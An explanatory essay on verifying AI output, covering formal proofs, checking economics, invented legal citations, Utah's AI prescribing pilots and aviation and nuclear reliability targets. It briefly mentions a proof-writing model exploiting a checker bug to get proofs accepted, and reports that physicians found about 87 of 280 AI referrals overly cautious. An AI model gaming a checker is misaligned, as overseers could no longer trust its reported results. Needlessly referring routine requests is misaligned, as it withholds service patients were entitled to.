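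Mathematicians can prove that two spaces are not smoothly the same by finding an invariant that differs between them. An invariant is a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that are smoothly the same. OpenAI released six papers, and the main one uses an invariant based on Khovanov homology, a theory that began with the study of knots. The Lean proof instead uses a count of objects called nonabelian monopoles.

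Lean checked that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but GeekRadar notes that the Lean theorem does not include this claim. The theorem also leaves out the argument from Khovanov homology. Morrison (2026), who helped develop the method behind that argument, regrets in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that it has no Lean proof yet. Morrison has started writing one and invites others to use their AIs to work on it.

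Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted 327,902 lines of Lean in the release, but the definition of the conjecture takes only a few lines, adapted from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. A mistake in those few lines could make the whole proof worthless. If the definition had left out the condition that the space must resemble a sphere, a four-dimensional doughnut would have counted as a counterexample, and Lean would have accepted the proof. A badly chosen definition used only inside the proof can't cause this problem, because Lean's kernel has checked that the proof establishes the stated theorem.

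This division of labour saves readers a lot of work. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten earlier results with Lean proofs. They fill 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. To check the translation into Lean, a reader has to compare only the statements of the results, not the proofs. Reusing an existing statement saves even more work. When Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, comparator confirmed that they had proved the statement already in Mathlib.

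### Proofs that programs don't crash

The same method works for software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. They converted the tests automatically into formal specifications, and Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

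EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. The result is finite-set zero for one kind of failure, on a set far too large to test case by case.

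The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but a sound checker makes reading them unnecessary. Anthropic gives the older example of seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which attackers can often exploit. A sound checker can't accept a proof that faulty code is safe, so in some cases Claude had to fix the code first.

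The theorem does not show that these libraries have no bugs, since a program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy the same specification. OpenNET reports that Claude proved a stronger result for one component, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard for its data format. The 239 proofs are for programs compiled for RISC-V chips, but most phones and laptops use other chips, which run different compiled code.

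### Errors outside the proof

A proof can be valid for the wrong specification. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) gives an example from Cryspen's library for ML-KEM, a method for exchanging encryption keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. Since its first version in August 2024, the library's formal specification had computed a different function from the one in the official standard, FIPS 203. The build settings also made the proof tool accept the relevant module without checking it, so nobody noticed that the code didn't match the specification.

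Completing the proofs would have brought that mismatch to light, but it wouldn't have made the specification right. If programmers had then changed the code to match, they would have had a proof that the code computed the wrong function. (The two companies are in a public dispute, and this is one side's account.)

Proofs about software also rely on assumptions about the machine. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a Lean verification of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The verification assumes that its developers correctly translated the official description of RISC-V chips, that certain lookup tables are right, and that the system's memory behaves consistently. If any of these assumptions is false, the system can fail even if every step of the proof is valid.

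Even with a correct specification, the program that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. Lean proves statements about source code, which a compiler then turns into machine instructions that rely on supporting code called the runtime. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz tests on a version of zlib verified in Lean found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs avoid the compiler problem because they are about the compiled instructions.

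The checker can be faulty too. Running several kernels protects against a bug in any one of them, but the Lean Language Reference lists a bug shared by all of them among the remaining risks. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs, programmers working separately did make some of the same mistakes. The risk of a shared bug is still much smaller than the risk of an error in an unchecked proof, because a kernel is short and many people have examined it. But a model rewarded for every accepted proof may come across a bug that no honest user would trigger.

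### From ordinary language to logic

Few people ask questions in a formal language such as Lean. To check an answer written in ordinary language, a system first has to translate it into a formal one, usually with a language model.

Suppose a shop wants to stop its chatbot from misstating the returns policy. Its staff write the policy once as a formal rule: customers may return an unused item within 30 days of delivery. In each conversation, a model translates the customer's message into the facts the rule requires, and a program applies the rule. A customer writes, "I bought this lamp five weeks ago, it came last Tuesday and I haven't used it." If the model enters five weeks as the time since delivery, the program applies the rule correctly to a false premise and concludes that the customer is too late.

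The rule rarely changes, so the staff can review it as carefully as they like. I expect most of the remaining errors to be in the translations of messages, because the staff can't review every one.

ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 evaluation of how well Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, translates requirements into logic. On a benchmark called CLEVER, Claude wrote "arguably valid" formal specifications for 98.8% of the problems. The figure was 81.3% under the benchmark's stricter scoring, which tests whether a specification is equivalent to a reference version.

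The gap between 98.8% and 81.3% may not consist of mistakes, because an ordinary description often allows more than one reasonable reading. But if even 1.2% of specifications are wrong, a perfect proof checker can't correct them and will certify some programs that don't do what the user asked for. These were also programming problems, whose descriptions tend to be much more exact than a customer's message, so the 98.8% probably overstates how well a model would translate everyday questions.

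### Calculators and databases

Many chatbots can call a calculator or query a database. Like a proof checker, these tools are exact only in the sense that they give the right result for whatever the model enters. If a user asks what 127 boxes cost at $82 each, a calculator will correctly return 10,414 for 127 × 82. But the model may enter 28 instead of 82, overlook that the price is per pallet, or copy the result as 10,141.

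Sato points out that a model may also skip the calculator, either because it works out small products itself or to save space during long reasoning. Using the tool has its own risk. Researchers have found that a model's uncertainty about the next token rises sharply just after it receives a tool's result. In an invented example, if a model enters the right sum 99.5% of the time and then reports the result correctly 99.8% of the time, about 0.7% of its answers are wrong even though the calculator is always right.

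Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors. It can send every multiplication to the calculator and insert the result directly into the answer, so the model cannot miscopy it. But the model still has to choose what to multiply.

A database query can be valid and still answer a different question from the one the user asked. If a user asks how many customers a company lost in March, a model may write a query that counts the accounts closed that month. The count is exact, but it includes people who closed one account and kept another. A reader who sees only "The company lost 312 customers in March" can't tell that anything is wrong. Showing the query next to the answer would help only readers who understand queries.

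### Claims without a specification

Arithmetic and formal proofs are what Majumdar calls fully verifiable tasks, because the question alone determines the answer. Most claims about the world can't be checked without outside information. To check that a museum opened in 1932, a program needs a record of opening dates, and it can then test only whether the claim agrees with that record.

A program can't check other claims from records alone. Before it could check that a drug is safe for a particular patient, someone would have to define "safe" as a level of risk, supply all the relevant facts about the patient, and provide a correct model of how the drug acts. Medicine has no complete model. A program can still check part of the claim, for example that the dose is below a published maximum or that a list of dangerous combinations doesn't pair the drug with any of the patient's other drugs.

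Many answers mix claims that a program can check with claims that it can't. A chatbot might tell a home buyer that a loan of $200,000 over 25 years at 5% interest costs $1,169 a month, and that rates will probably fall next year. A program can confirm the monthly payment with the standard formula, but no formula can confirm the forecast. If the chatbot released only what it could prove, the buyer would learn the monthly payment but get no help deciding whether to wait for lower rates.

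## What checking costs and how much it catches

A program can confirm the monthly payment on a loan, but for most claims about the world the checker is a person or fallible software. Such a checker costs money, misses some errors and objects to some correct answers. Whether it is worth using depends on four quantities:

- p, the error rate, which here means the share of answers that are wrong
- d, the detection rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that the check catches
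- L, the average loss from a wrong answer that nobody catches
- c, the cost of checking one answer

Checking every answer pays when p × d × L is greater than c, because p × d × L is the average loss that one check prevents. With a loss of $1,000 per undetected error and a detection rate of 90%, the most that a check can be worth is:

| Error rate | Value of one check |
|---|---|
| 10% | $90 |
| 1% | $9 |
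| 0.1% | $0.90 |
| 0.01% | $0.09 |

As models improve, full checking can therefore come to cost more than it saves, even though errors remain. Suppose a check takes a person a few minutes and costs $5. Full checking then breaks even at an error rate of 0.56%. At an error rate of 0.6%, a business that checks everything lets through errors in only 0.06% of answers. If a new model lowers the error rate to 0.5%, checking no longer pays for itself. A business that stops checking lets through all the errors, so its customers get about eight times as many wrong answers as before. Its total cost per 1,000 answers, including losses from errors, still falls from $5,600 to $5,000.

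This calculation assumes that the business pays for the losses. If a wrong answer costs the customer $1,000 but the company only $50, the company has no financial reason to check until the error rate exceeds 11%. Regulators can shift more of the loss to companies by making them liable. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health, a company that is testing AI prescriptions for acne in Utah, from disclaiming legal liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service.

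### False alarms

Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong answers but also flags 5% of correct ones. If 1% of answers are wrong, 10,000 answers divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The checker misses 10 wrong answers, or 0.1% of all answers. Of the 585 answers it flags, only 90 (15%) are wrong. If the model improves until only 0.1% of its answers are wrong before checking, the checker still flags about 500 answers, of which only nine are wrong.

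False alarms can cost far more than the checker. If the software costs one cent per answer and human review costs $5 per flag, checking 10,000 answers costs about $3,000 at an error rate of 1%, or $34 for each error caught. At 0.1% the cost per error caught is about $290, and at 0.01% it is about $2,900, which is more than the $1,000 the error would have cost. These figures assume the reviewer resolves every flag correctly.

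Automated fact-checking can cost much less than human checking. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) describes SAFE, a fact-checker that splits a long answer into claims and searches Google for evidence about each. It cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human annotators. SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

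If those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of claims and the annotators on more than 20%, not counting claims on which both made the same mistake. That would make SAFE more accurate than the annotators as well as cheaper. But suppose a checker misjudges 7% of true claims and 7% of false ones, and a model gets 1% of its claims wrong. The checker would flag more than seven true claims for every false one. Deleting every flagged claim would remove most of the errors, but also 7% of the correct claims. Newer checkers are probably more accurate, but newer models also make fewer errors, and the proportion of flags that are false alarms depends on both.

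### Why people miss rare errors

Human checkers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as experiments on visual search have shown. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything give up sooner on each image and become more inclined to answer "nothing there".

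Some of these misses happen because people get used to pressing "no" and press it by mistake. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could take back their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also allowed corrections, but their volunteers still missed many rare targets in harder images.

The exact percentages from luggage screening can't be assumed to apply to legal memos, but the direction matters. Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, which reduces the gains from a better model. If a reviewer catches 93% of errors when half of the answers are wrong but only 70% when 1% are wrong, then at the lower error rate 0.3% of answers are still wrong after review, not the 0.07% that a constant detection rate would give.

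A different problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was nearly always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed 59% of such events, while students without an aid noticed 97%. The aid also sometimes recommended a wrong action that the gauges plainly contradicted, and students followed about 65% of those recommendations.

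Airport scanners partly compensate for the rarity of real weapons by inserting fictional ones into images of real bags. This gives screeners weapons to find regularly and measures how many they miss. An editor could plant errors in AI-written text in the same way. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors and 21 real ones, the text probably had about 30 real errors, of which about nine remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and someone must remove all the planted errors afterward.

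Many people who use AI for legal questions may not check the answers at all. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 first-person accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for legal advice. A minority of these people compared several models or asked other users before acting. Most accounts didn't mention any checking, though some of their writers may have checked without saying so. Comparing models catches fewer errors than one might expect, because models often make the same ones.

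*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in which those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. The paper interprets the extra checking as a reaction to being misled. It could equally be that students who check more find more invented citations.

### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that when AI makes legal work more efficient, it also creates a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand. As a result, Yuvaraj argues, the net value to lawyers (time and money saved minus the cost of verification) is often negligible. The argument is based on lawyers' duties, above all the duty not to mislead a court.

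Those duties change the calculation at the start of this section. A business can stop checking once the expected loss is small enough, but a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist has breached a duty however rarely the model invents cases, so the lawyer still has to check the output of a better model.

The harm also occurs outside court. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025), Yuvaraj notes that Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report containing allegedly AI-generated mistakes. Yuvaraj expects negligence claims against lawyers to follow.

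Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis, and Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) criticises the paper for offering no new empirical evidence. It also objects that practitioners want savings on parts of a file, not a tool for all of it. Leigh Vickery of Level Legal, writing in Law Journal Newsletters (2026), is more sympathetic, accepting that verification takes a lot of work for core legal tasks but saying that it takes little for low-stakes ones. On this view, as eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) summarises it, serious work is limited by the time, skill and attention that verification takes, not by how fast AI produces text.

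The disagreement depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Suppose a memo citing 20 cases takes six hours to write by hand, and a model drafts it in a few minutes. Confirming that each case exists takes a minute per case, or 20 minutes in all, so the lawyer still saves well over five hours. Reading each case to see whether it supports the memo takes perhaps 15 minutes per case, or five hours, which cuts the saving to less than an hour. In this example, the paradox roughly holds for a lawyer who reads every case. It doesn't hold for one who only confirms that the cases exist, but that lawyer will miss every real case that the model has misread.

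The word "correspondingly" is harder to defend, because a model that writes twice as fast doesn't make a memo of the same length slower to check. Checking time grows with the amount of text lawyers decide to use, so a firm that produces the same number of memos as before keeps whatever it saves on drafting.

Automated checkers might reduce the cost, but Yuvaraj doubts it. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, the paper concludes that automated systems may have the same weaknesses as the tools they check. That is a good reason not to rely on them alone, but the concern is weaker when checking whether a case exists, because a program can look that up in a database of real cases.

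Direct measurements of review time come mostly from programming. In a 2025 trial, the evaluation group METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to save time. On those tasks, they accepted less than half of what the AI generated and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That was too little time to account for the whole slowdown.

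In METR's February 2026 update, by contrast, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the range of uncertainty included zero. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Models have also improved a great deal since then. The trials show that the balance between drafting and checking can shift within a year, so any fixed claim that AI does or doesn't save time is a poor guide.

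### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in which someone relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. According to Vaquill, a seller of legal software, the database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

The total has risen tenfold in fifteen months, at a fairly steady pace. Jones (2025) noted 212 cases on 16 July 2025, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 on 4 June 2026. The database grew by about four cases a day between those dates, and by about five a day from June to October. Some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

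These numbers can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database also includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, except for some judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. So it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that the other side noticed but the court never mentioned.

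Checking a citation probably costs too little to explain why people file invented ones. If looking up a case costs $5 of a lawyer's time and filing an invented one loses $5,000 on average in fines and wasted work, checking is worth it whenever more than one citation in a thousand is invented. Better explanations from those above are that people trust fluent text, don't know that a model can invent a case, or have checked many citations without finding a bad one.

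Courts have begun to demand the check outright. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a change to one American state's court rules under which filings must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The second half of that requirement is the expensive half. The same article cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, so using a specialised product doesn't remove the need to read the cases. (Those products have changed since the study.)

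### Checking some answers and not others

When checking every answer is too expensive, the obvious choice is to check those with the most at stake, which are the ones with the highest p × L in the notation above.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, and 100 of them are wrong. Half of the errors are among 1,000 answers of a recognisably risky kind, and half are among the other 9,000. A reviewer has time to check 1,000 answers and catches 90% of the errors in the answers they check. They will catch about nine errors if they choose answers at random, and 45 if they check the risky ones. Checking the risky answers catches five times as many errors but still leaves 55, including 50 in answers the reviewer never sees.

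Ranking answers by the model's own confidence is convenient, but it misses errors that the model makes confidently. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* gives an example from Indian law. The models did well on established contract principles and historical case law, but their rate of high-confidence errors reached 31.7% on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. A law office could therefore have a person check every answer about a recently amended statute, however confident the model is.

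Random sampling is used to estimate the error rate, including among answers nobody expected to be wrong. It stops few errors itself. A reviewer who checks a random 10% of answers and catches 90% of the errors in them stops only 9% of all errors. It makes sense to spend most of the budget on the risky answers and some of it on a random sample of the rest, because without that sample nobody will find out if the risk ranking is wrong.

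### Utah's prescribing pilots

Staged release combines these methods over time. People check every output at first, then fewer as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with AI that issues prescriptions, under a scheme that temporarily relaxes state law for selected companies.

Nolla Health's year-long pilot began on 5 October 2026. Patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions, and the AI recommends a treatment for mild to moderate acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily, up to the 500th patient. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes this stage as covering about 500 further patients.) After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

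The designers have also reduced the harm from each error. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can only choose among preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. A wrong cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug, so a lower rate of checking is easier to justify here than in most of medicine.

The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Disagreement isn't the same as error, however, as an older Utah pilot shows. In that one, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Per 1,000 requests, they come to this:

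- The AI recommended renewing 720. The first physician agreed with about 655 of these and asked for more information on the other 65.
- A second physician looked at the disputed cases. In the end, at least one of the two physicians considered about 698 renewals appropriate.
- The AI referred the other 280 requests to a clinician. Physicians thought that about 87 of these referrals were overly cautious.

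The second review raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. It couldn't have lowered the rate, because the second physician saw only cases the first had questioned, so nobody rechecked renewals the first had wrongly approved. The 97% is therefore a generous figure. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a good result for the AI, but it also means that a single reviewer can't measure an error rate much below the rate at which reviewers disagree.

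There were no reports of serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still authorising every request then, so this is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

A third company, Legion, must meet explicit targets before its checks loosen. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system with which physicians disagree 3% of the time would still meet the first target about 13% of the time by luck, and one with a 2% disagreement rate would meet it 44% of the time. Either system would almost certainly miss the second target.

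Critics object to the whole design of the Doctronic pilot, and in April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend it. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous", and that even a renewal can require judgement about whether a patient's condition has changed. The letter is right that review becomes episodic, since most patients get a prescription that no physician has seen once the checks become less frequent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the remaining checks would reveal a problem.

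### What a weekly sample can detect

Suppose the physician in the acne pilot reviews 20 randomly chosen prescriptions a week and recognises every wrong one. The chance of finding at least one is:

| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | In one week | In 10 weeks | In 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 8% |

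Checking a sample of this size will soon reveal that one prescription in twenty is wrong, but it could easily miss an error that affects one patient in a thousand for the rest of the pilot. If the physician recognises only 70% of wrong prescriptions, the 55% in the table falls to 43%.

A small weekly sample may catch an error but still be slow to show that the error rate has changed. Suppose physicians normally disagree with 4% of prescriptions, as the company's figure allows, and a software update doubles this to 8%. In a weekly sample of 20, the expected number of disagreements rises from 0.8 to 1.6, which is hard to tell from chance. If the company investigates whenever there are three or more in a week, it will take about five weeks on average to react, and it will also have a false alarm about every 23 weeks.

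The number of patients hardly affects these chances, as long as it is much larger than the sample, but it does determine what share of them the review protects. Twenty prescriptions are a tenth of 200 but only a thousandth of 20,000, and even the patients in the sample may have started using the cream before anyone reviews their prescriptions. The pilot can also catch a bad prescription through weekly check-ins, after which patients who aren't improving go to a clinician. The check-ins should reveal a cream that doesn't work, but they're less likely to reveal one that works and was still the wrong choice, for example because it is unsafe in pregnancy and the patient is about to become pregnant.

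## How safety-critical engineering sets and meets reliability targets

Engineers who build airliners, nuclear reactors and chemical plants know that some failures will get past every check. They set a limit on how often each kind of harm may happen, then design the system to stay within it. The limit is lower for worse harms, but it is never zero.

### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set limits for *failure conditions*. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic pressure, regardless of which faults caused it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aeroplanes, sorts these conditions into five classes.

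| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

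The last figure, one in a billion, comes from a short calculation in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification rules:

1. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. A new design should do no worse, so the limit for all its systems together is 10⁻⁷ per hour.
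3. Nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets that limit until engineers have analysed all its systems together. Regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

EASA admits that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. The FAA traces the calculation to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have one catastrophe per million hours from them, the historical rate for all those causes combined.

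A failure condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour could still occur during a large fleet's lifetime. A fleet of 2,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulates 150 million hours, which gives such a condition about a 14% chance of occurring at least once. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would be expected to have 15 catastrophes.

The FAA warns that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates the failure can happen. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them and the other rules described below have had an acceptable safety record.

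### Core damage once in 10,000 reactor-years

American nuclear regulators long avoided saying how safe a reactor had to be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, recounts in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* that no method for calculating the risk of a reactor accident existed until 1975.

In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee proposed that large-scale fuel melting should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It also proposed a separate limit on how often a melt leads to a large release of radioactivity, partly because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures made it hard to demonstrate a much lower melting frequency with any confidence.

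Later guidance kept this division. Proposals described by the NRC (1997) allow core damage once in 10,000 reactor-years and a large early release once in 100,000. On average, a hundred reactors at these limits would have one core-damage accident a century and one large early release a millennium. The NRC intended its safety goals as a general guide for writing regulations, not for licensing individual plants.

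The NRC (2000) also mentions a performance measure of "zero reactor accidents" in its strategic plan. This is what the first section calls observed zero, and it is compatible with a target above zero. A hundred reactors exactly at the core-damage limit would have a 90% chance of operating for a decade without such an accident.

The advisory committee also judged what risk was tolerable from nuclear power partly by comparing it with coal, its main competitor. Pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours generated. For a nuclear plant producing the same amount, the committee proposed a limit of 10 delayed deaths from cancer and a goal of fewer than two.

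### As low as reasonably practicable

British law goes further than fixed limits and requires employers to reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained what "reasonably practicable" means in a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this definition in *ALARP "at a glance"*.

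The British rule is stricter than the break-even calculation in the previous section. Suppose a safety check costs $5 and prevents injuries worth $4 on average. A business that only compares the two figures would drop the check, but the British rule requires the business to keep it, because $5 is not grossly out of proportion to $4. The duty also grows as technology gets cheaper, since a precaution that was once far too expensive may become affordable.

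Asquith gave no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. In 1980, the American advisory committee put numbers on its own version of the rule, proposing that plants spend up to $1 million to avert each delayed cancer death, $5 million for each early death, and twice the expected saving to prevent economic damage.

### Safety integrity levels

Factories, refineries and railways often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, or standards derived from it. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, explains that the standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable given "the current values of society". The standard assumes that zero risk doesn't exist.

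Ladkin objects that almost anything can count as safe under this definition. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads at the time, and people kept driving, so society apparently accepted the risk and the roads were "safe". I think the objection is right. The standard provides a method for meeting a tolerable level of risk, but someone still has to choose that level and defend the choice.

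To reduce a risk, engineers add *safety functions*, such as a valve that cuts off the fuel when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets how reliable it must be. The instrument maker PR electronics gives the ranges:

| Level | Probability of failure each time the function is needed (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
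|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The low-demand column is for functions that the plant needs at most once a year. For these, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* divides the tolerable rate of accidents by the rate of demands to get the permitted probability of failure. If the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once in ten years and the operator will tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years, the protection may fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which is in the range for SIL 3.

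The operator can divide this budget between two devices. If a mechanical relief valve fails on one demand in 100, an electronic cut-off that fails on one in 50 is enough, because 1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000. The electronic cut-off then needs only SIL 1. The multiplication is valid only if the two devices fail independently.

### Meeting the target with parts that fail

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, asking what would happen if each of the system's functions stopped or worked at the wrong time. They then classify the results by severity. They also have to consider combinations of failures, because several that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together.

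Aircraft designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must ensure that the aircraft survives the failure. The FAA would not normally accept a design in which one broken part causes a crash, even if the calculated probability of that failure were 10⁻¹². It also counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. Two hydraulic pumps with the same power supply may count as a single pump.

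Separation protects backups from shared physical causes such as fires and leaks. *Diverse redundancy*, the use of backups with different designs, protects against a mistake in one design. But if the designers make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, the backups fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

A backup that has failed unnoticed provides no protection, so meeting the target also depends on how often someone tests the backup. Suppose a backup fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and mechanics test it every 100 hours. Just before a test, the chance that it is broken is about one in 1,000. If the main system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance of losing both at that point is about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If mechanics tested the backup only every 10,000 hours, that chance would rise to almost 10⁻⁷ per hour just before each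 test.

Some systems can also fail into a safe state. A level crossing that loses contact with its train sensors can lower its barriers, which delays drivers but prevents a collision. An aircraft in flight has no such option, so it must keep enough equipment working to land. A reactor is in between, because it can stop its chain reaction in seconds but its fuel will still need cooling.

Monitoring continues after the design is in service. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so reports of them can reveal a wrong assumption before anyone dies. In the United States, pilots and mechanics can report them confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976.

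### Why aviation software has no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a hydraulic pump fails by observing many pumps of the same type. Many of these failures are random, because parts wear out and differ slightly. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures are systematic, so a second copy of a program fails on the same inputs as the first.

Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a program has a probability of failure in use because nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Correcting 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while correcting a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. The failure rate therefore depends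 on the operational profile and can't be worked out from the number of bugs.

A very low failure rate is hard to demonstrate because nobody can test a program for billions of hours before it flies. The FAA therefore accepts *development assurance*, in which manufacturers follow a process designed to find and correct mistakes. The process must be more rigorous for software whose failure would be more severe.

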